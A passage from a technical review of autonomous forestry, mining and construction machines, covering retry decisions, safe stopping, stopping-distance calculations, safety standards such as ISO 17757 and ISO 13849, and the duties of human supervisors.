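Detecting the unseen log would therefore be worth more than a third attempt at the others.

The formula assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. This is too optimistic if the machine reuses the same wrong measurement. If the commanded position is 70 cm from the log, even an accurate crane will almost certainly miss again. To allow for this, let *q* be the probability that a second attempt succeeds after a failed first one:

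*P* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*cq*

With *p* = 0.875, one retry gives the following success rates:

| Second attempt | All failures detected | Two-thirds detected | None detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| As good as the first (*q* = 0.875) | 98.4% | 94.8% | 87.5% |
| Half as good (*q* = 0.44) | 93.0% | 91.1% | 87.5% |
| Certain to fail (*q* = 0) | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |

Even with a new measurement, *q* is usually lower than *p*. A misaligned camera gives the same offset every time, and a log hidden by snow is as hard to see in the second picture as in the first. The logs that need a second attempt are also, on average, harder to grip than the rest.

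In the log-clearing trials of Sideris and colleagues, what happened after a failure mattered more than the failure rate. On the flat pile where the fixed rule got stuck on a false target, it delivered logs in 11 of 15 attempts, and a program trained on demonstrations did so in 16 of 22, a success rate of 73% for both. But the trained program cleared 99.5% of the logs, and the fixed rule cleared only 62%. If the fixed rule's failures had been independent, the chance that three given attempts in a row would fail was only about 2%.

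### Changing something before the next attempt

A retry is more likely to work if the machine first changes whatever may have caused the failure. The ADAPT forklift, for example, sometimes has to approach a pallet a second time, which takes up to 30 seconds. Huemer and colleagues saw this several times, mainly when it moved pallets between places on the ground.

A loading task with four pallets took ADAPT 14.6 minutes on average, so one extra approach of 30 seconds would make the task about 3% longer. An extra approach for every pallet would add about 14%. Huemer and colleagues expect that more recovery routines would mean fewer interventions but longer tasks. This is plausible, but they did not test it by running the forklift with and without the extra routines.

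Sometimes the machine should change its aim instead of measuring again. One of the programs that Sideris and colleagues tested tended to grip too high. On the flat pile it closed above the logs twice, so the researchers lowered its targets by a fixed amount, and later by more. It went on to clear 98% of the logs. A machine could apply a similar rule itself, such as aiming 10 cm lower after two empty grips, as long as it also had a limit on depth.

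For some jobs, repeated attempts are the normal way to work. Kadokawa, Alcantara Tacora and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation*, trained a program to remove partly buried objects with an excavator's ordinary bucket. A single scoop seldom frees such an object, so the machine has to clear the soil around it first. The program works in a loop:

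1. The excavator lifts its bucket out of the way, and a camera records the shape of the ground and the visible part of the object.
2. The program chooses where to dig, how deep, and how far to drag the bucket.
3. The excavator digs and lifts the bucket.
4. The software checks whether the bucket holds the object or only soil, and the excavator empties it at a different place in each case.
5. If the object is still in the ground, the loop starts again with a new picture.

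On a real 12-tonne excavator, with steel obstacles on open ground, the program succeeded in over 90% of trials. A fixed rule that dug at a set distance from the object's centre succeeded in less than 20%. Although it received a new position each time, it kept scooping near the centre and often pushed the object out of the work area. A second program, trained with less variation in soil and obstacles, also succeeded in less than 20% because it kept digging in similar places. A new measurement therefore helps only if the machine can choose an action that suits it.

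The successful program took about 230 seconds per object, compared with about 100 for an experienced operator. Each dig took about 40 seconds, mainly because the program cannot detect an object falling out of the bucket, so it moves cautiously to prevent this. Emptying the bucket took about 14 seconds, so the total time implies roughly four digs per object. A limit of one retry would have stopped many of these jobs before they were finished.

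### Vision-language models and learned recovery

Designers cannot write a recovery branch for every failure, so some researchers use a vision-language model to choose the response, and others train a program to correct itself.

Ahmad and colleagues tested the first approach in a household simulator and on a small two-armed ABB YuMi robot. When their model finds a problem, it can add a missing condition to the behaviour tree. For example, if a cube blocks the hole where a peg should go, the model adds the condition that the hole must be empty. A planner then looks for an action that makes this true, and the robot removes the cube before placing the peg. If the robot cannot pick up the obstacle, the model can propose a new skill, such as pushing, with a code template. The complete system corrected all 16 recorded failure cases on the real robot. On a heavy machine, however, engineers would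 have to test any newly written movement before the machine used it, so the model should choose only from recoveries they have already approved.

*Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) combines a vision-language model with a separately trained recovery policy. During a task, the model compares recent images with the scene at the start. If the robot has stalled without disturbing anything, a person demonstrates the task. If something is out of place, the model selects a recovery, such as pushing down a ring stuck on a peg, and the recovery policy carries it out within a time limit. The model then checks whether the scene is ready for another attempt. If the recovery fails, or the robot has not learned a suitable one, a person demonstrates the recovery. After two interventions in a row, a person carries out the whole next attempt, which prevents an endless cycle of failures.

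Liu and colleagues used two simulation benchmarks and four real robot workstations. On the real robots, training on the collected experience raised the average success rate from 23.8% to 77.5%, and the recovery skills raised it to 87.5%, eliminating about 44% of the remaining failures (10 of 22.5 percentage points). On one task, human intervention fell from 87.5% to zero over four rounds of training, but each round added human demonstrations to the training data, so the robots reached this result only after people had shown them how to recover.

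Without special training, learned policies are poor at correcting their own mistakes. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) tested several policies on a small desktop robot arm. Most were vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions directly into movements. The best recovered from 31% of the failures where recovery was possible, and the worst from 3%. One policy recovered in 2 of 31 cases, and in none of the 17 that arose while it was packing several objects. It also often got stuck repeating a movement. A likely reason, according to Liu and colleagues, is that most training data show successful runs from ordinary starting positions, so the policies are trained on few examples of failed scenes.

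Simulators can supply the missing examples without damaging equipment. In *ReCoVLA* (2026), a vision-language model classifies failed simulated runs by type, by the stage at which recovery should begin and by the objects involved. It also selects the rewards for training a recovery from each type. *FailSafe* (2025) describes a model that takes control of a simulated Franka arm every ten steps. If it detects a failure, it outputs a corrective movement and then returns control to the original policy.

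Published tests in which a vision-language model chooses the recovery seem to involve only simulators and small robots. The best evidence for heavy machines comes from Kadokawa and colleagues' excavator, whose program learned one narrow task on flat ground. This evidence doesn't show that a general model could choose safe recoveries for a forwarder on a slope.

### When recovery is dangerous

A recovery that is harmless in one stage can injure someone in another. For example, retrying the gripping stage usually begins with opening the grapple, which is safe when the jaws are empty or on the ground. But if a faulty pressure sensor indicates an empty grapple while the crane is holding a log, opening it drops about 90 kg of wood. The machine should therefore lower the grapple to the ground before opening it, and should lower it only if nobody is underneath. It should also wait for a swinging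 load to settle, because a badly timed correction can make the swing larger.

A failed grip can also leave a log pile less stable than before. Sideris and colleagues note that closing the grapple moves the surrounding logs as well as the captured ones. A log may end up balanced on the edge of the pile and roll down at the next touch. The machine needs a new image of the pile before it tries again, and people have to stay away between attempts, even though the crane isn't moving.

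On a slope, repeated digging or pulling can move the machine. Kadokawa and colleagues restricted their method to flat terrain because the forces on the bucket could lift the excavator or make it slide downhill. A program that pulls harder on a stuck boulder after each failure makes this more likely, because it also increases the force on the machine. Digging may also remove soil that supports the tracks. The excavator should check its tilt and position after every attempt and stop if either has changed unexpectedly.

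A harvester has even fewer options when its saw jams partway through the trunk of a standing tree, because the harvester head may be the main thing controlling which way the tree falls. Releasing the trunk to get a better grip, which would be sensible for a log on the ground, could bring the tree down on the machine or on someone nearby. Driving away could break the uncut wood. Unless its designers have tested a specific recovery for this situation, the harvester should keep its grip, stay where it is and call the supervisor. People should stay out of the area where the tree could fall, because wind may bring it down before help arrives.

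Designers therefore need to list the permitted recoveries for each stage. A single routine for the whole machine, such as "open, return to rest and try again", would be right after a missed log but could kill someone if the tree were half cut.

### Another attempt or a call for help

If another attempt is safe, the choice depends on how much time it is likely to save. Let *T* be the time for another attempt, *H* the time lost if the machine calls a person, and *q* the probability that the attempt succeeds. Calling immediately costs *H*. Trying first costs *T*, plus *H* if the attempt fails, so the expected cost is *T* + (1 − *q*)*H*. Another attempt is worthwhile if

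*q* > *T* / *H*

Suppose an attempt takes 30 seconds, as ADAPT's longest second approaches did, and calling a person loses three minutes. The machine should try again if the chance of success is above one in six. If each attempt also has a 2% chance of causing damage that takes an hour to repair, the expected time lost per attempt rises by 72 seconds, and the required chance of success rises to 57%. This calculation covers only lost time and damage. Any risk of injury must first be within its own limit, however much time an attempt might save.

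Each failed retry also suggests that the cause is still there, which makes the next retry less likely to succeed. Suppose half of all first failures have a lasting cause that defeats every retry, and the other half are chance events, after which a retry succeeds 87.5% of the time. The first retry then has a 44% chance of success, above the one-in-six threshold. If it fails, the probability of a lasting cause rises from 50% to 89%, and a second retry has only about a 10% chance, which is below the threshold. The machine should therefore retry once and call a person if that fails.

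If the machine can safely skip the object, *H* should be the loss from skipping it instead of the loss from a call. If missing a log is equivalent to losing one minute of machine time and another attempt takes 30 seconds, the attempt needs at least a 50% chance of success. With the same 44% chance, the forwarder should leave the log and record its position.

These calculations lead to a simple rule:

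1. If the machine cannot confirm that the next movement is safe in its present state, it stops and calls.
2. If the likely cause is still there, it changes something before trying again, such as the measurement, its position or the method.
3. It makes another attempt only if *q* is greater than *T*/*H*. Otherwise it skips the object if the job allows this, or calls.
4. If several objects in a row fail, it calls even if it could skip each one.

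Designers can estimate *q* from the machine's records by counting how many failed first attempts were followed by a successful second one. They should do this separately for each stage and each kind of recovery, because a new measurement may often correct a missed grip but not free a log frozen to the ground. Until they have enough records, one retry is a sensible limit for actions that normally succeed at the first attempt. Jobs like freeing a buried object need a higher limit, based on how many attempts a successful run usually takes.

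## Bringing the machine to a safe stop

A machine that has run out of permitted recoveries must stop and wait for its supervisor. Sometimes it must stop much sooner because a person has walked into its path or the planning software has gone wrong. A planner with a faulty map may keep sending commands to drive, and a frozen computer may leave its last command in effect. The safety layer therefore needs its own connection to the brakes and valves.

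### Two machines with separate stops

La Hera and colleagues gave AORO a manual, wireless emergency stop that is entirely separate from the rest of the system, so a person holding the transmitter can still stop the machine if the vision computer crashes. The device is simple enough to test thoroughly, but it helps only if somebody is watching and presses the button in time.

The forklift ADAPT also has an automatic stop. One computer does the planning and perception, while a programmable logic controller (PLC), a simple industrial computer with predictable timing, operates the hydraulics and handles emergency stops. The obstacle detector of Huemer and colleagues works in four steps:

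1. A laser scanner at the front measures points in the scene. The software keeps those above the ground and within a set height range, so an overhanging tree crown does not count as an obstacle.
2. The software groups neighbouring points into objects and tracks how each one moves.
3. It extends the outline of the forklift, plus a clearance, along the expected path.
4. If an object lies in that space, or its predicted movement would lead to a collision, the forklift makes an emergency stop.

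The detector does not use the path planner's map, so an obstacle missing from the map can still trigger a stop. It also does not need to recognise the object, so a stack of bricks triggers it just as a person does.

ADAPT then stands still instead of steering around the obstacle, and waits until a person has checked the path and pressed a button. Steering around it would require a new path from the planner, and an error in the planner's map may be why the forklift was heading for the obstacle. A pedestrian might also step in the same direction as the forklift. Stopping requires only working brakes. The drawback is that the forklift waits for a person even when the obstacle is something a driver would go round, such as a heap of sand.

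The detector and the planner are not fully separate because they run on the same computer, so one crash could disable both. The detector also covers only forward driving. Huemer and colleagues considered it unnecessary in the fork direction, where movements are slow and short, but someone could still step between the forks and a pallet.

EU-OSHA's *Artificial intelligence-based vehicular automation fitted to excavators to automate trenching* describes a retrofitted excavator with eight safety measures: a video feed, a proximity radar, alarms, status lights, a digital boundary around the work area, physical barriers along it, and both hardwired and wireless emergency stops. Layering such measures adds much protection only if no single cause, such as dust, can disable several of them at once.

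### Stopping distance

A detector has to see far enough ahead for the machine to stop in time. During the reaction time *t*, between the moment the obstacle becomes visible and the moment the brakes take effect, the machine covers a distance *vt* at its full speed *v*. The brakes then have to remove the kinetic energy ½*mv*². If they slow the machine at a constant rate *a*, they apply a force *ma*, so they need a distance of *v*²/(2*a*). The total stopping distance is

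*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

The following examples assume a firm surface, no skidding and a deceleration of 1.5 m/s² on level ground. The last column assumes the same brake force on a 9% downhill slope, where gravity reduces the deceleration by about 0.88 m/s². The reaction times and decelerations are illustrative, not measurements from particular machines.

| | Forklift | Haul truck, level | Haul truck, downhill |
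|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 6 km/h (1.67 m/s) | 40 km/h (11.1 m/s) | 40 km/h (11.1 m/s) |
| Reaction time | 0.5 s | 1 s | 1 s |
| Deceleration | 1.5 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² | 0.62 m/s² |
| Distance before braking | 0.8 m | 11 m | 11 m |
| Braking distance | 0.9 m | 41 m | 99 m |
| Total | 1.8 m | 52 m | 111 m |

The truck is less than seven times as fast as the forklift but needs about 30 times the distance to stop on level ground, mainly because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. If the truck's sensors can reliably detect a person only 40 metres ahead, the same formula limits its speed to about 34 km/h on level ground.

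The detector must also allow for people walking towards the forklift. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 2.6 metres in the 1.6 seconds the forklift takes to stop, so the detector has to react at a distance of at least 4.3 metres, more than twice the stopping distance.

Reaction time matters just as much for an excavator's arm. According to EU-OSHA, the trenching excavator's software detects and classifies a pedestrian in less than a second, then pauses the machine. A bucket swinging at 30 degrees per second with a reach of 9 metres would travel up to 4.7 metres in that time, before it began to slow down.

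A braking test leaves out part of this delay. ISO 17757, *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019), is the main standard for autonomous machines in those industries. It measures braking from when the on-board brake system receives the command until the machine stops, which excludes the time for sensing, computing and any radio transmission. For stops that a person triggers remotely, the standard recommends that suppliers state the expected and maximum delay before the brakes engage. At 40 km/h, a two-second delay adds 22 metres to the stopping distance.

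### Safe states for each stage

ISO 17757 distinguishes the safe state from a *halted state*, in which the machine is stationary and needs an operator's action to move again. A machine can be in a safe state while it is running, and a halted one can still be dangerous, depending on the stage:

| Stage | Danger if all movement simply stops | Safer state |
|---|---|---|
| Driving on a slope | The wheels lock and the machine slides, or the brakes lose pressure and it rolls | Stationary after steady braking, with brakes that hold without engine power |
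| Carrying a raised load | The forklift tips forward or the load slides off | Stationary after gentle braking, with the load on the ground if the space below is clear |
| Crane extended | The log keeps swinging, and its weight pulls the machine to one side | Crane slowed smoothly, and the log on the ground if nobody is near |
| Tree half cut | The tree falls in an uncontrolled direction if the harvester head lets go | Saw off, grip and brakes on, and everyone outside the area where the tree could fall |

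Designers can reduce these dangers before any stop. ADAPT keeps its forks at a set height and angle while driving, so it begins a sudden stop from a more stable position. AORO's lowered chassis has the same effect during crane work.

The safety layer needs to distinguish the stages without relying on the task manager, because a fault in the task manager may be the reason for the stop. It can instead take direct measurements, for example using a switch on the mast to detect that the forks are up, or a pressure sensor to detect that the harvester head is gripping something. But each additional sensor and rule makes the safety layer harder to test. In a simpler arrangement, the ordinary control software gets a few seconds to lower the load or slow the crane, and then the safety layer cuts the power whether or not the software has finished. This works for a hanging log but not for a half-cut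 tree, which needs a grip that holds without power.

### The three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways to stop:

| Category | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The machine immediately cuts power to whatever drives the movement | The saw motor on a harvester |
| 1 | The machine uses power to stop in a controlled way, then cuts it | A haul truck that brakes steadily and then switches off its drive |
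| 2 | The machine stops in a controlled way and keeps the power on | A crane that holds its position while it waits for the next command |

A category 0 stop depends on the fewest parts but is the most abrupt. On a hydraulic crane, cutting the current to the valves lets springs push them shut, which can halt the boom within a fraction of a second while the log keeps swinging. A category 1 stop is gentler, but the controller has to keep working until the movement ends. A timer that cuts the power after a fixed delay limits this dependence on the controller.

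Category 2 suits ordinary pauses, but not emergencies. ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, allows only categories 0 and 1, because a fault could start the movement again if the power stays on. The harvester therefore has to keep its grip when it loses power, for example through valves that trap the oil in the gripping cylinders. One machine may need different categories at the same time, such as an immediate stop for the saw and a controlled one for the arm.

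### The minimal risk condition

Engineers of self-driving cars use the related term *minimal risk condition* for the state a vehicle should reach when it cannot continue its trip. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) describes the vehicle slowing down, pulling over, stopping and turning on its hazard lights. An ISO standard (2024) distinguishes this condition from the *minimal risk manoeuvre* that leads to it, and sets minimum requirements for two basic manoeuvres, a straight stop and a stop within the lane.

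The choice of manoeuvre matters on a haul road too. A truck that can no longer locate the road may only be able to brake in a straight line. On a bend with a radius of 200 metres, a braking distance of 41 metres would leave it about 4 metres outside its intended path, possibly in the oncoming lane or against the edge of a drop. A truck that can still determine its position reliably should follow the bend while it brakes.

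The remaining risk can be "minimal" and still be unacceptable. *When Stopping Fails* points out that a stopped car can obstruct others. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017), which concerns a vehicle that shields motorway roadworks, includes a case in which the vehicle stops in an acceleration or deceleration lane and traffic entering or leaving the motorway runs into it. In another case, the vehicle is supposed to stand still but drifts sideways into a traffic lane at about 0.4 m/s. The sensors that monitor its surroundings are inactive in this mode, so it cannot detect approaching trucks. A machine should therefore keep checking that it is stationary after it stops.

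It may also help to let a stopped machine drive a little further to a more acceptable place, which *Automated vehicles* (2026) considers for road vehicles. The paper puts the risk of standing on a motorway's hard shoulder slightly above the accepted threshold, so there is no need to decide immediately what to do next. A haul truck that stops just beyond a crest, or a forwarder that blocks the only trail out, could similarly crawl to a better spot. This is reasonable after the loss of a rear camera, for example, but not if the fault affects the brakes, the steering or the sensors that cover the new route. The designers have to decide in advance which faults permit the move.

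### When the radio link fails

A stop command sent by radio cannot arrive when the radio has failed, so designers make the machine need a regular heartbeat message to keep moving. A *watchdog* is a timer on the machine that restarts whenever a valid message arrives. If the timer runs out, the machine stops. Each message should include a number that changes, so the machine can reject old messages that a faulty transmitter might repeat. The same kind of timer on ADAPT's PLC could stop the forklift if the planning computer froze.

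The time limit is a compromise between a late stop and a needless one. Suppose a haul truck should receive ten messages per second, and the link loses 1% of them at random. A watchdog that stops the truck after two missing messages in a row would do so about 3.6 times per hour:

36,000 × 0.01² = 3.6

With a limit of three missing messages, the truck would stop about once every 28 hours, and with a limit of five, about once in 30 years of continuous operation. Raising the limit from two to five delays a necessary stop by 0.3 seconds, during which the truck travels 3.3 metres at 40 km/h. This extra distance is small enough to accept on a road with a 52-metre stopping distance, as long as the designers include the delay in the reaction time.

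Real links do not lose messages so evenly. A pit wall or a dense stand of trees can block the signal for several seconds, and every truck that passes the same place will stop there. A longer limit is a poor remedy, because a truck at 40 km/h covers 56 metres in five seconds. Adding another transmitter or having trucks slow down before a known gap would be better. A machine with reliable obstacle detection on board may be able to finish a short, simple movement without the link, but a remotely operated one has to stop because nobody can see where it is going.

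If each needless stop takes three minutes to clear, 3.6 stops per hour take up 18% of the truck's working time. Needless stops also create hazards, because an abrupt stop can shift a load or surprise the driver behind. Supervisors who no longer take the alarms seriously may restart the machine without looking, or disconnect the device that keeps stopping it.

ADAPT's obstacle detector triggered most of its interventions, many of them near the edge of the map. Huemer and colleagues propose smaller safety distances for fixed obstacles and larger ones for people and moving objects. This would probably reduce the number of stops, but the safety layer would then have to distinguish people and moving objects from fixed obstacles. If it mistook a crouching worker for a stone and used a margin of 2 metres, the forklift could stop in time only if the worker did not get up and walk towards it.

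### When one machine in a group stops

A stopped machine can become an obstacle for the others. Suppose one haul truck follows another at 40 km/h, and the first brakes and sends a warning. If both brake equally hard and the second starts braking 1.5 seconds later, the gap between them shrinks by about 17 metres. If the warning never arrives, the second truck has to detect the stationary truck with its own sensors and needs the full 52 metres to stop.

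How a neighbouring machine should respond to a stop also depends on the stage of the work. If an excavator stops with its bucket inside a truck's body, the truck must stay where it is, because driving off could wrench the bucket sideways. If the truck stops halfway through reversing into position, the excavator should keep its bucket away from the cab and must not tip out its load. Each machine needs information on where the other stopped and what it was doing. A machine without that information should stay out of the shared space.

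Wherever a supervisor monitors machines remotely, ISO 17757 requires an all-stop system that halts all of them. If the risk assessment shows a need, people on the site must also have a separate remote stop that halts all autonomous machines either within a certain range of the device or in the whole operating zone. After either stop, a person has to act before a machine can move again.

An all-stop button may not stop every autonomous machine in the operating zone, so its reach is worth checking. The first edition of ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2017) defined an all-stop system as one that halts every autonomous machine in the zone, but its detailed requirement covered only the machines under one operator's control. The 2019 edition uses the narrower meaning throughout. If two supervisors share a zone, one supervisor's button could therefore leave the other's trucks moving.

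Stopping every machine is the right choice when someone is missing or a machine's position is unknown. It is excessive when a truck has a flat tyre, since it may leave loaded trucks standing on ramps across the mine. Closing the affected section of road and stopping only the trucks heading for it would interrupt less work, but this requires correct position data and a working network. The all-stop system is still needed when either of these fails.

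### Performance levels and learned perception

A safety layer can fail too. The standard ISO 13849 grades the safety-related parts of control systems by how often they may fail dangerously. A failure is dangerous if the safety function would not work when needed. It does not necessarily lead to an accident, because there may be nobody in the way at the time.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between them |
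|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 330,000 hours |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 to 1 million hours |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million to 10 million hours |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million to 100 million hours |

Suppose a mine operator has 100 trucks that each run 5,000 hours a year. If the trucks' emergency brakes meet level d, the operator should expect one dangerous failure of these brakes somewhere in the fleet every 2 to 20 years.

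Engineers calculate the level from how long the system's components last, whether a second channel takes over when the first fails, what share of dangerous faults the system detects by itself, and how well the design prevents one cause from disabling both channels. This calculation works for relays, valves and pressure switches because their makers know how often they wear out. Ordinary software does not wear out, so the standard relies on a careful development process instead. A reviewer can compare the rule "stop if brake pressure falls below 80 bar" with the program line by line.

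Neither method suits a neural network that recognises people, because it has no parts that wear out and no reviewer can tell from its millions of numbers whether it will recognise a worker kneeling behind a pipe. It can miss that worker every time, even when every component is working correctly. Adding a second network may not help much if both were trained on similar pictures.

Testing cannot easily fill the gap. To show with 95% confidence that a dangerous failure occurs less than once in a million hours, engineers would need about 3 million hours of representative operation without one. At 5,000 hours a year, that is 600 machine-years, and a new version of the network could make the earlier results doubtful. The required accuracy is also very high. A machine that meets one person per hour and misses one in 10,000 fails dangerously 10⁻⁴ times per hour, 100 times the upper limit for level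 d. The trenching excavator's software was trained on more than 1.7 million examples of pedestrians, according to EU-OSHA, but that number does not measure the share of people the software misses.

Learned perception is still useful if it can only make the machine operate more cautiously. It might slow a truck at the first sign of a person, while a simpler certified device, such as a laser scanner with a fixed protective field, makes the final stop. A false detection by the network then slows the truck unnecessarily, and a missed detection removes an extra safety margin, but neither error can cancel a stop. This arrangement works well for a slow forklift but is harder to apply to a haul truck at 40 km/h, because the simpler device would have to detect a person reliably at more than 50 metres, through dust and rain.

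ISO is drafting two standards that address the problem, but neither is ready for manufacturers to follow. *Earth moving machinery* (ISO/CD 6135), a committee draft, covers the *safety of the intended functionality*, meaning hazards that arise when nothing is broken. It leaves broken parts to the existing ISO 19014 series and excludes machines that keep learning after development. *Earth-moving machinery* (ISO/WD 25366), an earlier-stage draft, proposes using techniques from human-factors research to assess what it calls "indeterminate safety control systems".

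### What the standards require

ISO 17757:2019, which ISO confirmed as current in 2024, requires every machine to be able to stop itself with on-board equipment, besides the two kinds of remote stop. The brakes and steering must reach their working temperature and pressure before the machine enters autonomous mode, and the machine must remain in a safe state if it loses stored braking energy. It must also show which mode it is in, because a truck waiting for its next load looks the same as one that has been switched off for repair. The standard recommends a flashing blue light for autonomous mode and a flashing green light for manual. Another signal must show when the machine is in "approach mode", in which it will not move unless someone on board acts.

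Other important choices are left to the designers. The general requirement is that safety-related controls reach an "appropriate" level. It does not name that level, but gives ISO 13849 as one of several examples of how to determine it. The provisions on remote stops set no maximum delay. Both choices depend on the risk assessment, so two manufacturers could comply with quite different machines. In New South Wales, the mining regulator's guidance, *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (NSW Resources Regulator, 2020), says this assessment should cover stop systems, communications and perception. Mines there have to report any failure to stop.

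ISO 17757 also excludes remote control, which has its own standard, ISO 15817. A forwarder that drives itself but has a remotely operated crane would need to satisfy both, and its designers would have to work out what happens at the handover between autonomous and remote control.

Industrial vehicles have more specific rules. ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, assigns performance levels to individual functions, including level d for detecting people. It also sets requirements for preparing the areas where the trucks run, but this preparation is much easier in a warehouse than on a building site where the ground changes every day. ISO's working draft *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots* covers robots in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, but it does not cover industrial trucks. Neither document fully covers a forklift like ADAPT, and nor does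 the one for earth-moving machines.

ISO 18497 is the relevant series for farm machines. Its first part, ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024), covers design principles and vocabulary. European adoption of the series has been uneven. The standards catalogue lists the European version of the part on operating zones, CEN's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2022), as unpublished and records a decision in February 2026 to reject it.

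Forestry has the largest gap in standards. ISO's *Tractors and machinery for agriculture and forestry*, a draft revision of the standard for control systems, covers tractors in both industries but self-propelled ride-on machines only in agriculture, so it excludes forwarders, which are not tractors. There seems to be no published standard specifically for autonomous forestry machines. The most natural substitute is ISO 17757, which states that many of its provisions can apply to other machines on worksites. Its rules for stopping the vehicle are sound, but designers have to work out for themselves how to stop a forwarder safely with a log in the air, or a harvester with a tree half cut.

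## Deciding what the supervisor does

A machine that has stopped safely waits for a person to decide whether it may continue. The same person may have marked out the work area that morning, and may have to steer the machine out of a ditch in the afternoon. These tasks call for different information and skills, so designers should specify each one separately. A supervisor can have four duties:

| Duty | What the person decides | Time available | Who can do it |
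|---|---|---|---|
| Approving the plan | Whether the job, the work area and the limits are right | Minutes or hours, before work starts | Someone who knows the site and the job |
| Authorising an action that cannot be undone | Whether this cut may go ahead now | As long as the machine can safely wait | Someone who knows the dangers of the action |
| Clearing a stop | Whether the reason for the stop has gone | As long as the stopped machine is safe | Often anyone with a clear view |
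| Taking over | How to move the machine by hand | Very little if a load is unstable | A trained operator |

### Approving the plan

The supervisor of the forklift ADAPT approves limits, not individual movements. Once the forklift has its zones and a number of pallets to move, it chooses which pallets to move and which routes to take. On the trenching excavator that EU-OSHA describes, an operator sets the line of the trench and the digital boundary, and a person has to start the machine before it can dig autonomously.

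Software can check whether a route stays inside a boundary, but it can't account for something missing from its map, such as a buried pipe. Skilled excavator operators can feel the resistance of a water pipe that the automatic system might not detect, so companies still rely on manual digging at complicated sites like city streets. A trench plan should therefore mark the sections that a person will dig.

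An approved plan can also go out of date. The harvester SAHA, from the DigiForest project, navigates with a map that walking robots and drones made earlier. The project scanned the same Swiss forest in March, October and July, and the amount of undergrowth hiding the trunks differed each time. A storm could change the forest much more. An approval should therefore state the date of the map and which events would cancel it, such as a storm or a new team working nearby.

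### Authorising actions that cannot be undone

A forwarder that grips the wrong log can put it down again. A harvester that cuts the wrong tree cannot correct the mistake, and the falling tree could kill someone. SAHA, which weighs 4.5 tonnes, therefore does everything up to the cut by itself and leaves the cut to a person:

1. The operator selects a tree on the map.
2. SAHA drives to within reach of the tree, comparing its laser scans with the map to find its position.
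3. The arm moves the harvester head to the trunk and clamps it.
4. The operator presses a button, and the saw cuts.

*DigiForest* calls the cutting operations "fully automated" in one passage but describes a button for the supervisor in another, so the label alone does not show what the supervisor has to do.

The button comes at a good point in the job because the clamp already holds the trunk but the saw has not touched it, so SAHA can wait or let go without harm. Once the saw is halfway through, stopping is itself dangerous. Designers of other machines can apply the same rule by asking for authorisation in the last state where the machine can safely wait or back out.

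Before pressing the button, the operator should check that this is the right tree, that the grip is sound, and that nobody is in the area where the tree could fall. SAHA's camera and laser scanner sit on the side of its arm, so the trunk may hide part of that area. The operator may need a second view, from a drone or a safe place on the ground.

The check is only useful if the operator makes it. Suppose a harvester clamps 200 trees a day, and one in 1,000 is the wrong tree. The operator should refuse one cut every five days on average. Someone who pressed the button every time without looking would be right 99.9% of the time and would have little reason to suspect a problem. DigiForest gives trial figures for its walking robot and drones but none for the harvester's cuts, so there is no evidence of how often the operator prevented a mistake. Designers could measure how often operators catch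 mistakes by occasionally sending the harvester to a wrong tree with its saw disabled.

An authorisation should cover one action and expire after a few seconds. Otherwise, a command delayed by a poor radio link could start the saw after somebody has walked up to the tree or after the harvester has moved to another tree.

Authorisation also takes up the supervisor's time. An excavator that needed approval for every scoop would save hardly any labour, so it makes sense to require approval only for actions whose consequences are both serious and permanent, such as felling a tree or digging beside a gas pipe.

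### ADAPT's override procedure

Clearing a stop and taking over both begin with a machine at a standstill. Huemer and colleagues give the forklift's supervisor this procedure:

1. *Pause.* A light on the outside of the forklift signals an error. The behaviour tree pauses at the current action, and the forklift remains in an emergency stop.
2. *Assessment.* The supervisor judges how serious the error is and chooses between resuming and manual control.
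3. *Resume.* If the work can continue, the supervisor presses a button on a certified safety remote. The tree carries on with the paused action.
4. *Manual control.* If it cannot, the supervisor switches to manual mode on the same remote and operates the forklift's functions directly until the problem is solved.
5. *Restart.* After manual control, the supervisor switches back to autonomous mode and starts the task again.

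Assessment is the hardest step because the light shows that something is wrong but not what. People on the site can follow the state of the system on a tablet. When the machine stops for an obstacle, the supervisor only needs to look along the path. A failed pick-up takes more judgement because the path can be clear while the pallet sits crooked on the forks.

When the same button clears every kind of stop, a supervisor can easily confirm the wrong thing. The tablet could instead show a question that fits the stop, such as "Is the path clear?" or "Is the pallet fully on the forks?" For a few faults, such as a brake that has lost pressure, the tablet should not show an option to resume.

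Not everyone who clears stops needs to know how to drive the forklift. Huemer and colleagues sorted the interventions in their trial by the knowledge each required. An ordinary site worker could have handled most of them, and about a quarter needed a forklift operator. Only one intervention, after satellite positioning failed, needed a robotics engineer, but it accounted for 10 of the 13 minutes of manual control. A site could therefore let its workers clear blocked paths, reserve manual mode for trained operators, and have an engineer on call.

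Training for a takeover need not be long for someone who already drives the machine. The maker of the trenching excavator offers a two- to three-week certificate course, online or in person. It covers operating the machine from the cab and remotely, and setting boundaries and emergency stops. Everyone else on the site also gets safety instruction.

A person can also share control with the software instead of taking over completely. Yousefi, Chen and Sharf (2023), in *Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots*, propose this for a feller-buncher, a machine that cuts trees and gathers them into bunches. The level of autonomy can vary from fully manual to fully autonomous. The operator's joystick movements are one input to the software, and only the software's output reaches the machine. This can smooth out clumsy movements, but Yousefi and colleagues cite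 earlier research in which people felt less comfortable with this kind of control even when it improved their performance. Sharing control this way would also be a poor choice after a software fault, because the operator's commands would still pass through the software that may have failed.

### Handing control back

The most easily overlooked danger is that the task manager's stored information may be out of date after the person has solved the problem. The person may have changed where things are and which stages are complete.

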